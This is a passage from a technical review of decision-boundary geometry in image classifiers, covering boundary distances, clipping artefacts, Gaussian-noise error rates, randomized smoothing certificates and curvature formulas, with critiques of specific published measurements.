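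These results suggest that the boundary behaves as if flat in random subspaces, at least for ordinary networks from 2016, but they don't show that it is flat in every direction. Suppose a CIFAR-10 boundary bends strongly in only fifty of the 3,072 dimensions. A random unit vector has a component of only about 0.13 in the subspace they span, so random tests mostly measure the other dimensions.

### What two-dimensional slices hide

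A plane through an image is a subspace with m = 2. If the plane is random and the boundary is flat, the distance to the boundary within the plane is about √(n/2) times the shortest distance, or about 39 times on CIFAR-10. A boundary 0.1 from the image is then about 3.9 away within the plane, so a plot of ordinary size may not show it.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness*, made two-dimensional plots around an image and marked the line where the correct class ties with the highest-scoring wrong class. The image was far from that line when the axes were chosen at random. When they replaced one axis with the direction of an attack, the line was within one brightness level per pixel of the image. They found the same pattern with three attacks that used different loss functions.

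Plots of the loss around an image showed a small, steep valley for a CIFAR-10 network with standard training and a wide, shallow one for a network of the same design with adversarial training.

Choosing an attack direction as an axis solves the problem of distance, but the plot doesn't show the other 3,070 dimensions. A part of the error set that is broad in the two plotted directions looks large even if it is extremely thin in the others, and a thin part that passes just beside the plane doesn't appear.

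A two-dimensional plot can also miss bending in the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues plotted planes that contained the nearest boundary point and one random direction, and saw almost straight boundaries with corners where two class boundaries met. That fits their theory, but a random direction is unlikely to line up with the few directions in which a boundary might bend most.

### Distance by frequency band

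The features a network uses may lie in particular directions, which random subspaces do not single out. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues therefore chose subspaces by spatial frequency in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020). The discrete cosine transform represents an image as a sum of wave patterns, from gradual changes in brightness across the whole picture (low frequencies) to patterns that alternate from one pixel to the next (high frequencies). They ran a version of DeepFool that could change the image only within one block of neighbouring frequencies, and called the distance it found to the decision boundary the margin in that block.

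On CIFAR-10, each block contained 8 × 8 patterns in three colour channels, or 192 dimensions. If the direction to a flat boundary were unrelated to frequency, every block's margin would be about √(3,072/192) = 4 times d. As expected, blocks taken from a random basis all had similar margins.

On MNIST and ImageNet, networks with standard training had small margins in the low-frequency blocks and large margins in the high-frequency blocks. On CIFAR-10, the margins were fairly even across the blocks.

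To find out whether the data or the network design caused this pattern, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies in every training image and trained again. On MNIST and ImageNet, the pattern of margins reversed. When they removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images, the margins at high frequencies became very large, while accuracy on the original test images dropped by only about 3 percentage points. Both experiments support their view that a network's boundary lies close to images only along directions that help separate the classes in the training data.

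They then repeated the measurements on adversarially trained networks, with ℓ2 perturbation limits of 2 on MNIST, 1 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on ImageNet. Margins grew in every band, most of all at high frequencies. This is odd, because on ImageNet the high-frequency margin under standard training was already much larger than any change used in the adversarial training, and on CIFAR-10 the training attacks changed mostly the low frequencies and hardly touched the high ones.

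The linear formula helps explain this. The margin in a block is d/√s, where s is the share of u's squared length that lies in the block. If s falls from 1/16 to 1/1,600, the margin in that block rises from 4d to 40d even if d stays the same. When a network stops using high-frequency features, its boundary becomes nearly parallel to those directions, and the margin there rises sharply.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues showed on artificial data that small shifts can cause such a switch. Their points had 100 dimensions and two useful features. The first was tiny, but a single straight cut along it separated the classes. The second was large, but the classes alternated along it, so separating them took many cuts. When the first feature's size was below 0.2, the network relied on the second and barely used the first. Above 0.5, it used only the first. Accuracy was 100% throughout, so the test results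 did not show that the boundary had turned.

A few altered images are also enough to move the boundary locally. The researchers took a trained CIFAR-10 network, replaced 100 of its training images with DeepFool examples that kept the correct labels, and trained it a little further. The boundary moved far away from those 100 images in the direction of the original attack, but changed much less around 1,000 other images.

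The size of the high-frequency increase is less reliable than its direction. The researchers ignored the limits on pixel values because they wanted to measure the distance to the boundary even where no valid image exists. For adversarially trained networks, the plotted margins reach about 60 on CIFAR-10 and about 2,000 on ImageNet. Two valid images can be at most 55.4 apart on CIFAR-10 and 388 apart on ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels, so the largest margins extend to points that are not valid images. DeepFool also overestimates distances, as Croce and colleagues had shown a year earlier, and nobody knows how large the overestimate was in each band.

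### How clipping breaks right angles

Several earlier studies tried to count the close orthogonal directions around an image, but *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) reports that their directions were not orthogonal because their code clipped pixels to the valid range. Clipping a change to the image alters some of its entries but not others, which also alters its direction.

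Take an image with two pixels, one grey (0.5) and one black (0). The changes (0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, −0.3) are at right angles. But the black pixel can't get darker, so clipping turns the second change into (0.3, 0), which is only 45 degrees from the first.

Most pixels in MNIST images are black, so clipping removes most of the negative entries from a change. The remaining entries are mostly positive, which tends to reduce the angle between two changes. If all the pixels were black, two random orthogonal changes would be about 71 degrees apart after clipping.

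Paiton and colleagues checked the angles for 100 MNIST images under two published methods. Tramèr and colleagues (2017) used the first to count the dimensions of adversarial subspaces. He, Li and Song (2018) used the second, in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, to measure distances and neighbouring classes in many directions around an image. Neither method had any exactly orthogonal pairs left after clipping.

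Clipping is a serious problem for Tramèr and colleagues, because 25 vectors that lean towards each other don't establish 25 separate dimensions as orthogonal vectors would. Warren He and colleagues mainly compared the surroundings of adversarial examples with those of ordinary images, and found that they differed. Clipping affects both sides of that comparison, so the finding may well survive, although the directions they used don't cover the space evenly.

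### Fifty orthogonal directions

To avoid clipping, Paiton and colleagues built the pixel limits into the search. They looked for the shortest change δ to an image that met three conditions:

1. The network gives the changed image a wrong label.
2. Every pixel value stays between 0 and 1.
3. The change is orthogonal to all the changes already found for that image.

The search minimised 1/L + κ‖δ‖, where L is the classifier's loss for the correct label, δ is the perturbation, and κ is a weight tuned during the search. The term 1/L shrinks as the classifier becomes more wrong, and κ‖δ‖ penalises longer perturbations. The first solution approximates the nearest boundary point, and each later one approximates the nearest boundary point in any direction orthogonal to all the earlier ones. The procedure is greedy because it never revises an earlier choice, and all its distances are upper bounds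 on the true ones.

They ran it on 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that the networks classified correctly. The main comparison used two copies of ResNet-50, a common design, one with standard training and one with adversarial training at a limit of 0.5. The researchers stopped the search after it found 50 orthogonal directions for each image.

They reported the distances as accuracies. The following table shows the accuracy that remains if an attacker may move each image by up to ε, but only along the first, second or tenth direction found for it:

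| Limit ε | Standard, 1st | Standard, 2nd | Standard, 10th | Adversarial, 1st | Adversarial, 2nd | Adversarial, 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 62.9% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 4.8% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 89.0% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 84.5% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 54.5% | 73.6% |
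| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 5.5% | 17.3% |

Dividing each figure by the accuracy at ε = 0 gives a whole number of the 100 images. For example, 51.4% corresponds to 54 images whose distance to the boundary in the first direction is more than 0.1. Interpolating between the rows gives a median distance of about 0.11 in the first direction and 0.17 in the tenth with standard training, and about 0.84 and 1.5 with adversarial training. Adversarial training therefore increased the median distance by a factor of seven to nine in both directions.

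In both networks, the boundary is less than twice as far away along the tenth direction as along the first. If the boundary were a single flat surface, the tenth distance would be at least 3.2 times the nearest distance, so a flat boundary fits only if the search overestimated the nearest distance about twofold. With nine flat boundaries, one per rival class, a perfect search would have stopped after nine directions. This search found 50, though a few of the later ones could be left over from earlier inexact steps. Still, the simplest reading is that the boundary bends around the image in many dimensions, or comes near it in several separate sheets. Paiton and colleagues also measured the bending directly and found less of it after adversarial training.

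The results are different on MNIST, where an attacker limited to a change of 2 reduces the accuracy of a network with standard training to 1.8% along the first direction, but only to 93.6% along the tenth. The search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the images. Black pixels can only get brighter, which makes valid orthogonal changes hard to find, so the result may reflect the pixel limits as much as the network.

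Changes that reach the boundary become noticeable around the 20th direction in the adversarially trained network, but stay hard to see even past the 50th in the standard network. One ship, changed by a length of 1.12, could pass for a car at first glance, while a horse changed by 1.2 is still plainly a horse. Some of the adversarially trained network's more distant boundary points may therefore be places where the label should change.

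### Distances between the fifty directions

A boundary could be close along each of 50 axes but far away between them. To check, Paiton and colleagues started with the subspace of the first axis and added one axis at a time. In each subspace, they sampled 100 random directions and searched for the boundary along each one. The average distance to the boundary grew smoothly but less than proportionally with the number of dimensions, and most of the growth came in the first few. The ratio of the largest distance they found between the axes to the largest distance along an axis was consistently smaller after adversarial training, so the distance varied less with direction. In some slices, however, the boundary was much farther away between the axes than along them.

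One hundred rays are enough to estimate the averages. For one image, ten repeats with fresh rays gave a mean distance of 0.0933 with a standard deviation of 0.0007. The choice of which rays to count is a bigger problem than the number of rays.

Paiton and colleagues left out every ray that met the boundary outside the valid pixel range. They kept at least 60% of the rays for the adversarially trained network and at least 40% for the standard one, so they may have dropped more than half of the standard network's rays in some subspaces. The reported averages are too low because a distant boundary point is more likely to be out of range than a close one. Each axis ends at a valid image, and any weighted average of valid images is also valid. Rays that point between the known close points were therefore kept more often than rays that point away from them. The distances describe the part of each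 subspace in the direction of the attacks, and the boundary may be much further away elsewhere.

A binary search along each ray always finds a boundary point, but not always the first one, so it can overestimate the distance to the boundary. The search starts with a near point that has the correct label and a far point that has a wrong one. It checks the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats.

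Suppose a ray enters the error set at 0.30, leaves it at 0.31, and enters it again for good at 1.2. A search between 0 and 2 checks 1.0 and finds the correct label, so it discards all shorter distances. It then checks 1.5 and 1.25, finds wrong labels, and closes in on 1.2 without testing any point near 0.30.

Checking many closely spaced points along the ray would catch more such crossings, though any fixed spacing can miss a thinner one. The ray search used by Paiton and colleagues would have skipped most thin protrusions of the boundary. The smooth growth of distance, which they cite as evidence against sharp protrusions, therefore shows only that the boundary's broad outline is smooth. Their search for the 50 axes follows gradients instead of halving intervals, so it doesn't have this flaw, but it can also miss a narrow region.

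Each CIFAR-10 network also came from a single training run. Paiton and colleagues justified this with MNIST, where they trained five networks of each kind and found that the distances varied less between runs than between images. This is weak support because the two datasets behaved so differently. Their repeat of the experiment on a larger architecture, WideResNet-70-16, is a better check. Its distances were close to those of ResNet-50 with standard training and somewhat larger with adversarial training, which fits its higher robust accuracy. The gap between the two kinds of training was much wider than the gap between the architectures, and a sevenfold difference is unlikely to come from chance in a single run.

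### Which classes lie nearby

Paiton and colleagues recorded which wrong class each of the 50 directions leads into. They summarised the mix with entropy, which is zero if all the directions lead into the same class and rises as they spread more evenly over the nine wrong classes. In the ResNet-50 pair, entropy was higher after adversarial training for eight of the ten classes. It rose most for deer, from 1.41 to 1.98, and fell for birds and ships. The average over the ten classes rose from 1.52 to 1.70.

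They concluded that adversarial training surrounds an image with more classes, and that those classes are less related to it in meaning. However, the changes to the image seemed to become more meaningful. For example, when the adversarially trained network mistook an altered image of a ship for a car, the image had gained something like wheels.

The evidence for a wider mix of classes is weaker than the evidence on distance. In the WideResNet pair, entropy rose for only six of the ten classes, and the average rose only from 1.59 to 1.66. Entropy for cats rose from 1.56 to 1.97 in one pair and fell from 1.53 to 1.41 in the other. With ten images per class and one training run per network, these differences could be chance. Distance could also explain part of the effect, because the 50 directions reach much further out in an adversarially trained network and so have more chances to reach other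 classes.

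## Errors under random noise compared with a flat boundary

A search for close boundary points covers only a small part of the space around an image, while random noise samples every direction. The error volume, μ, is the share of noisy copies that the network misclassifies. If the boundary is flat, μ determines the distance d to the nearest boundary point, so flatness can be tested by comparing this predicted d with the d found by the search.

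### From an error rate to a distance

Suppose the error set is a half-space, meaning everything beyond a hyperplane at distance d from the image. A noisy copy lands in the error set when the noise moves the image by more than d along the direction that points straight at the hyperplane. That movement is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, so

$$\mu = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right), \qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

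Here Φ(t) is the probability that a Gaussian random variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. When the error rate μ is below one half, Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative, so d is positive.

Ford and colleagues consider a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so d is about 0.23. The input dimension n doesn't appear in the formula, but the noise gets longer as n increases. In three dimensions, noise with σ = 0.1 is typically 0.17 long, shorter than d. For a CIFAR-10 image, it is typically 5.54 long, so the nearest error is about 24 times closer to the image than a typical noisy copy.

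The noisy copies lie close to a sphere of radius 5.54 around the image, and the hyperplane cuts off a cap containing 1% of the sphere's surface. In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface is close to its equator, so a hyperplane that cuts off even 1% must pass close to the centre.

Ford and colleagues concluded that a network that makes some errors in noise should be expected to have close adversarial examples, even without a strangely shaped boundary. Even for a network trained on noise with σ = 0.1, about 40% of CIFAR-10 test images had an error rate of at least 0.1% in the same noise. If the boundary were flat, each of those images would be within 0.31 of an error.

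Lowering the error rate increases the distance d very slowly. At σ = 0.1, cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only about doubles d, from 0.23 to 0.48. Ford and colleagues calculated that even at σ = 0.6, a distance above 5 requires an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵.

### What the isoperimetric inequality bounds

The formula above is exact only for a flat boundary. For an error set of any shape, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits how far noisy copies can be from an error.

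The oldest isoperimetric inequality is about shapes in the plane: of all shapes with the same area, a disc has the shortest perimeter. It follows that a disc also gains the least area when we add a thin border around it. The Gaussian version replaces area with the probability that a noisy copy lands in the set, and the sets that gain the least are half-spaces. If E is the error set and μ its error volume, then for any border of width r:

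$$\Pr\big[\text{a noisy copy lies within } r \text{ of } E\big] \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

Setting r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ) makes the right-hand side Φ(0) = 1/2, so at least half of the noisy copies lie within that distance of an error. The median distance from a noisy copy to the error set is therefore at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), with equality when the error set is a half-space. For example, if a network has a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, at least half of its noisy images are within 0.23 of an error, however the network was designed or trained.

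The theorem does not limit how far the clean image, at the centre of the noise, can be from the nearest error. If the error set is everything outside a sphere of radius 5.71 around a CIFAR-10 image, about 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1 fall in it. The clean image is then 5.71 from the nearest error, about 25 times the half-space prediction of 0.23. The inequality still holds because a typical noisy copy is 5.54 from the centre and only about 0.16 from the sphere.

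A clean image can also be much closer to an error than the half-space formula predicts, as in the earlier example of a thin needle. The formula d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ) is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the distance from a clean image to the nearest error, and only measurements can show how accurate it is.

### The comparison by Ford and colleagues

In 2019, Ford and colleagues tested five networks. Three classified CIFAR-10 images and shared the same wide architecture. Mądry and colleagues had released two of these, one with standard training and one with adversarial training, and Ford and colleagues trained the third on noise with σ up to 0.4. The other two were Inception v3 networks for ImageNet, one with standard training and one with noise training. Ford and colleagues did not test an adversarially trained ImageNet network because nobody had released a robust one.

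For each test image, the experiment measured the noise level σ at which 1% of noisy copies got a wrong label, and the distance d to the nearest error found with PGD. If the boundary is flat, d should equal 2.33σ.

Most images fell close to the line expected for a flat boundary. Noise training and adversarial training both increased noise tolerance and distance to the boundary, with noise training having the larger effect on tolerance and adversarial training on distance. The adversarially trained network deviated most from the line, as its boundaries were further away than expected from its noise tolerance.

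The attack had an ℓ2 limit of 1, so no plotted distance can exceed 1. The half-space line reaches 1 at σ = 0.43, so any image that tolerates more noise must fall below the line, whatever the shape of its boundary. The limit especially affects the noise-trained networks, because the plot can leave out part of the distance they gained. Croce and colleagues used stronger attacks on the adversarially trained network and found a median distance of about 0.54, so the limit probably affects only a minority of its images. Some of that network's departure from the line may also come from closer errors that PGD missed.

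The flat-boundary prediction is accurate for some images and poor for others. It was close for one CIFAR-10 image, where a network with standard training misclassified about 1.7% of noisy copies at σ = 0.05. The formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.106, and PGD found one at 0.12. Ford and colleagues also averaged many of the misclassified noisy copies, which cancels most of the noise but keeps whatever the copies have in common. The average was only 0.33 from the clean image, compared with about 2.8 for a single noisy copy, and the network still misclassified it. We would expect this if the noisy errors lie on the same side of a broad, fairly flat boundary.

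A photograph of a panda gave a more mixed result. At σ = 0.08, the ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle", which predicts an error at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at the same label found an error at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. The error rate under noise gave a good estimate of the distance to the poodle region but did not reveal that the lemur region was much closer.

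### Isoperimetric saturation

Ford and colleagues also tested the isoperimetric inequality. They took 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, searched for the nearest error to each copy with 200 steps of PGD, and recorded the median distance. In all five networks, the medians were close to the upper limit that the inequality allows. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training moved the errors further from the noisy images mainly by lowering the error rate in noise, which raises the limit.

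The ratio of the measured median to this limit is the isoperimetric saturation:

$$\text{isoperimetric saturation} = \frac{\text{median distance from noisy copies to the error set}}{-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)}$$

This measure equals 1 for a half-space and is lower for any other shape. Georgiev, Franken and Mukherjee (2021) used it to compare training methods in *Heating Up Decision Boundaries*. They defined μ as the share of a ball around the image that lies in the error set, and chose the ball's radius r separately for each of 1,000 test images so that μ was 1%. They estimated μ from 10,000 random points in the ball, then ran 400 steps of PGD from each of 1,000 noisy copies of the image to get the median distance. The noise had σ = r/√n, where n is the number of input dimensions, so a typical copy was at a distance of about r from the image.

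On a wide CIFAR-10 network and a small MNIST network, noise training and adversarial training both moved the saturation closer to 1. Both also enlarged the balls, noise training more so, which agrees with the earlier results on noise tolerance. Three other CIFAR-10 networks, with 32, 44 and 56 layers, showed the same trend less clearly. A second MNIST network didn't show it, though its saturation was fairly high under every kind of training.

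Saturation is only a rough measure of flatness, however. In the earlier example, the boundary was a sphere around a clean image, 25 times further from the image than a flat boundary with the same error volume, yet it had a saturation of about 0.71 (a median distance of 0.16 against a limit of 0.23). PGD also overestimates distances, which raises the measured saturation. An increase in saturation is good evidence that the broad outline of the boundary became flatter, but small pockets could remain. Georgiev and colleagues found signs of such fine structure when they measured the same networks with random continuous paths.

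### Where the half-space model fails

MNIST is a clear exception, because adversarial training increased errors under random noise while protecting the network against small changes to each pixel. Ford and colleagues tested the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 reduced its accuracy to 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for a network with standard training. With pepper noise, which turns random pixels black, the accuracies were 27.5% and 81.4%.

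This is probably because the network learned to threshold its inputs, treating each pixel as either black or white. A small change to every pixel then has no effect, but a large change to a few pixels does. This also fits Croce and colleagues' finding that ℓ∞ training on MNIST left nearly every image close to the boundary in ℓ2.

Error volume also depends on the kind of noise. Ford and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 networks on a benchmark of corrupted images, averaging over five levels of severity. Under shot noise, which resembles the grain of a photograph taken in low light, accuracy was 59.3% after standard training, 82.8% after adversarial training and 91.8% after training on noise with σ up to 0.1. Under a severe loss of contrast the ranking reversed, and the same three networks scored 85.7%, 55.3% and 19.4%. A low error rate in Gaussian noise therefore does not mean that the error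 set has moved away in every relevant direction.

Gaussian noise is useful for checking whether a claimed defense works. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defenses, including JPEG compression and random resizing, that had seemed to resist attacks because they gave the attacker useless gradients. None of them improved accuracy on images with added Gaussian noise. Measuring that accuracy doesn't require gradients, so a defense can't pass the test just by hiding them.

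### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues turned the half-space formula into the guarantee behind randomized smoothing, which labels an image x by a vote over its noisy copies. If class A would get a share p_A of an unlimited number of votes and the runner-up would get p_B, no ℓ2 change shorter than R can alter the winner:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A, so R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If A is the correct class, then μ = 1 − p_A and R = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), which is the distance given by the half-space formula.

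The proof for two classes looks for the worst possible network:

1. Fix a change δ and compare noisy copies of x with noisy copies of x + δ. The two clouds of points have the same spread and different centres.
2. Among all networks that give label A to a share p_A of the copies of x, find the one that gives it to the fewest copies of x + δ. This network uses label A wherever a point is most likely to have come from x and least likely to have come from x + δ.
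3. How likely each origin is depends only on the point's position along δ. The worst network therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, at distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x.
4. Moving the centre from x to x + δ brings it closer to this boundary by the length of δ. Class A keeps more than half the votes as long as δ is shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes the same half-space as the region where a noisy point is more likely to have come from the shifted image than from the original.

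Ford and colleagues used the half-space as a model of the network's own boundary, and the distance it predicts can be too large or too small. In randomized smoothing, the half-space is the worst case, so R is a guaranteed lower bound on the distance to the boundary, though only for the smoothed classifier. If the network is linear, smoothing does not move its boundary and R equals the true distance, so no larger radius could be guaranteed for every network with the same vote shares.

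In practice, nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates a lower bound from noisy copies, which limits the radius. Even if 100,000 copies all get the same label, we can say with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is above 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. A larger guaranteed radius needs stronger noise or far more samples.

Stronger noise also makes images harder to classify. On ImageNet in 2019, smoothing with σ = 0.25 classified 67% of images correctly and guaranteed a correct label within a distance of 0.5 for 49% of all images. With σ = 1.0, it classified 44% correctly and guaranteed a distance of 3.0 for 12%. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, describes certificates of this type as the best-performing ones for randomized smoothing, and *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies the same radius formula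 to models that take both images and text.

### How smoothing changes the regions

Smoothing classifies an image by a vote over noisy copies. Parts of the error set with little volume don't change the result, so smoothing removes thin spikes. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) illustrates this with a jagged boundary that becomes smooth and moves further from the images.

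Smoothing also moves boundaries that are already smooth if they curve. Suppose one class occupies a ball of radius 10 in the CIFAR-10 input space, another occupies the rest, and σ is 0.1. Noise is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction, so it moves a point at distance s from the ball's centre out to about √(s² + nσ²). Most noisy copies stay inside the ball only if this distance is less than 10, so s must be below √(100 − 30.7), or 8.3. Smoothing has therefore moved the boundary inwards by 1.7, or 17σ. At σ = 0.18, the noise is about as long as the ball's radius, and the class disappears.

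In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020), Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues proved that any bounded region shrinks once σ is large enough. For two classes, they calculated that a ball of radius 1 vanishes at σ = 0.651 in three dimensions and at σ = 0.141 in fifty. Cone-shaped regions don't vanish, but their tips retreat by an amount proportional to σ. With two classes, the tip of every cone narrower than a half-space retreats this way. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) reports the same retreat in a toy example, where the smaller class had almost no region left at σ = 4.

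To see whether this happens with real images, Mohapatra and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on noise and smoothed each with the same σ. They measured accuracy for each class separately, along with the average certified radius R, counting it as zero for misclassified images:

| σ | Worst class | Best class | Average radius, all images | Average radius, correct images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
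| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 0.32 | 1.80 |

The average radius for correctly classified images keeps growing with σ, but fewer images are classified correctly, so the average over all images peaks at around σ = 0.5 to 1. Accuracy also falls unevenly across classes. At σ = 1.00, accuracy on cats, the worst class, was about 50 percentage points lower than on the best class. Mohapatra and colleagues attribute this gap to shrinking decision regions. That is plausible, but they didn't measure these networks' regions directly, and some classes may be harder to recognise in noise.

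The effect was much stronger in a network trained without noise. At σ = 0.5, smoothing reduced accuracy to zero for more than three quarters of the CIFAR-10 classes, while the best class reached 98%, evidently because nearly all noisy images ended up in the region of one class. This also shows a limit of the half-space model. Smoothing can misclassify an image only if at least half of its noisy copies are misclassified, but a single flat boundary in front of a correctly classified image always leaves more than half of the noise on the near side. Ford and colleagues found that the model fit well for noise weak enough to cause only 1% errors. With stronger noise, the network's regions behave more like pockets that the noisy copies leave in almost every direction.

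Noise training enlarges the regions of compact classes, which reduces the problem but doesn't exactly cancel the shrinkage. When Mohapatra and colleagues used 10 or 25 noisy copies of each training image per step instead of one, the accuracy of the worst class rose at every σ they tried (0.12 to 1.00). With 50 copies, it fell to zero at σ = 0.50. They took this as a sign of a deeper problem with noise training, though a failed training run could also cause such an abrupt drop.

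### When some of the noisy copies are discarded

Some systems discard noisy copies before the vote, for example when the network isn't confident about them. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) showed that the usual formula can then give a radius that is too large. Suppose a system discards nine out of ten copies and class A gets 90% of the remaining votes. Then only 9% of all the noisy copies are both kept and labeled A, and the proof by Cohen and colleagues applies to that 9% rather than the 90%.

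Their simplest counterexample has a one-dimensional input, two classes and noise with σ = 1. The system keeps a noisy copy only if it falls below −1, where the label is 0, or above 1, where the label is 1. By symmetry, the filtered vote changes at 0. For an input of −0.1, label 0 gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19, although the boundary is only 0.1 away. Calculating the radius from each label's share of all noisy copies, including the discarded ones, gives exactly 0.1.

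Khilji and colleagues also found label changes inside the supposedly safe radius in a confidence filter that other researchers had released. The usual formula remains valid if the set of noisy copies the system keeps is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The set of valid images is convex because each pixel value must be between 0 and 1, so the formula remains valid when the system discards noisy copies outside that range. It also remains valid when the system clips them back into the range, because clipping discards nothing and applies the same rule to every copy.

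## Curvature and flattening of the boundary

The half-space comparison tests for flatness indirectly, through the errors that random noise causes. A more direct method calculates how sharply the boundary bends in each direction at one point. Researchers who have used this method agree that adversarial training flattens the boundary near images. But some of the best-known results concern the curvature of the loss, not of the boundary. A boundary also gets flatter just by moving farther from the image, as the surface of a sphere does when the sphere grows.

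### Principal and mean curvature

Let z be the boundary point nearest to an image, and let F be the correct class's score minus the rival class's score. F is zero at z and positive on the image's side of the boundary. The gradient ∇F(z) is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the image, so every direction perpendicular to the gradient is tangent to the boundary. For a tangent unit vector v, the plane through z that contains v and ∇F(z) cuts the boundary in a curve. The boundary's curvature along v is the curvature of this curve at z, which is 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle that best fits the curve there.

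The formula comes from a second-order approximation of F. Let H be the Hessian of F at z, the n × n matrix of its second derivatives. Moving from z by t along v and by s towards the image changes F by about ‖∇F‖₂s + ½t²vᵀHv. The boundary is where this change is zero, so

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\kappa(v)\,t^2, \qquad \kappa(v) = -\frac{v^{\top} H v}{\|\nabla F\|_2}$$

A circle of radius R rises by about t²/(2R) over a sideways distance t, so its curvature is κ = 1/R. Dividing by the gradient's length matters because doubling F doubles its second derivatives without moving the boundary.

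The principal curvatures are eigenvalues of the matrix

$$S = -\frac{P H P}{\|\nabla F\|_2}, \qquad P = I - \frac{\nabla F\,\nabla F^{\top}}{\|\nabla F\|_2^2}$$

The projector P removes a vector's component along the gradient. One of the n eigenvalues of S belongs to the gradient direction; it is always zero and isn't a curvature. The other n − 1 are the principal curvatures (3,071 of them for CIFAR-10), and their average is the mean curvature. A boundary with a low mean curvature isn't necessarily flat, since a saddle that bends up by 1 in one direction and down by 1 in another has a mean curvature of zero.

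### Curving around an image or bulging towards it

With this sign convention, κ is positive where the boundary curves around the image and negative where it bulges towards the image.

At the nearest point z, the boundary can curve around the image only with a radius of at least d, but it can bulge towards the image arbitrarily sharply. A boundary point a small distance t to the side of z has a squared distance from the image of about d² + t²(1 − κd). If κ were larger than 1/d, this would be less than d², and z wouldn't be the nearest point. At d = 0.5, no principal curvature can therefore exceed 2. A needle-shaped part of the error set that points at the image and has a rounded tip of radius 0.001 would have a curvature of −1,000 in every tangent direction at the tip.

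*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) uses the same convention, in which a smaller change along a direction is enough to alter the label where the curvature in that direction is positive. Paiton and colleagues are less clear. They describe positive curvature as the boundary "bowing inward towards x", which sounds like a bulge towards the image. But they later write that the closest boundary points can have positive curvature only if the radius of curvature exceeds the distance to the boundary. This condition applies only to a boundary that curves around the image, so that must be what they mean by positive curvature.

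### Testing the formula on a sphere

Paiton and colleagues also argue that projecting the Hessian, as above, gives the wrong curvatures for a decision boundary. They instead treat one coordinate as a height, write the boundary as a function of the other n − 1 coordinates, and compute the curvatures of that function's graph. They compared the methods on spheres of radius r, where every principal curvature should be 1/r, and reported large errors for the earlier formulas.

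The sphere is easy to work out by hand. Let F(x) = ‖x‖², so that a sphere of radius r is the set where F = r². The gradient is 2x, with length 2r, and the Hessian is 2I. Ignoring the sign, the projected formula gives

$$\frac{P H P}{\|\nabla F\|_2} = \frac{2P}{2r} = \frac{P}{r}$$

P leaves the n − 1 tangent directions unchanged and maps the normal direction to zero. The eigenvalues are therefore 1/r in the tangent directions, which is correct, and 0 along the normal. If we wrongly count that zero as a curvature, its error is 1/r, and the average error over all n eigenvalues is 1/(nr).

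Paiton and colleagues report this error for a 2016 formula by Poole and colleagues that uses the projector above. The error matches 1/(nr) in all nine of their test cases. For example, it is 5.0 in two dimensions at radius 0.1, 0.2 in five dimensions at radius 1, and 0.01 in ten dimensions at radius 10. The formula gets every curvature right, and the whole error comes from including an eigenvalue that isn't a curvature. For CIFAR-10, including it would change the mean curvature by 0.03%.

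The criticism of a formula in Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis is stronger. The thesis prints the projector without dividing the gradient by its length. On a sphere this still gives 1/r in the tangent directions, but on a general surface it can mix the normal direction into the other eigenvalues. However, the reported errors, up to 150,000, are much larger than the printed formula would produce. After truncation to two digits, all nine values match the results of subtracting the number ‖∇F‖² from every entry of the identity matrix instead of subtracting the matrix ∇F∇Fᵀ, so they probably reflect a coding error in the test.

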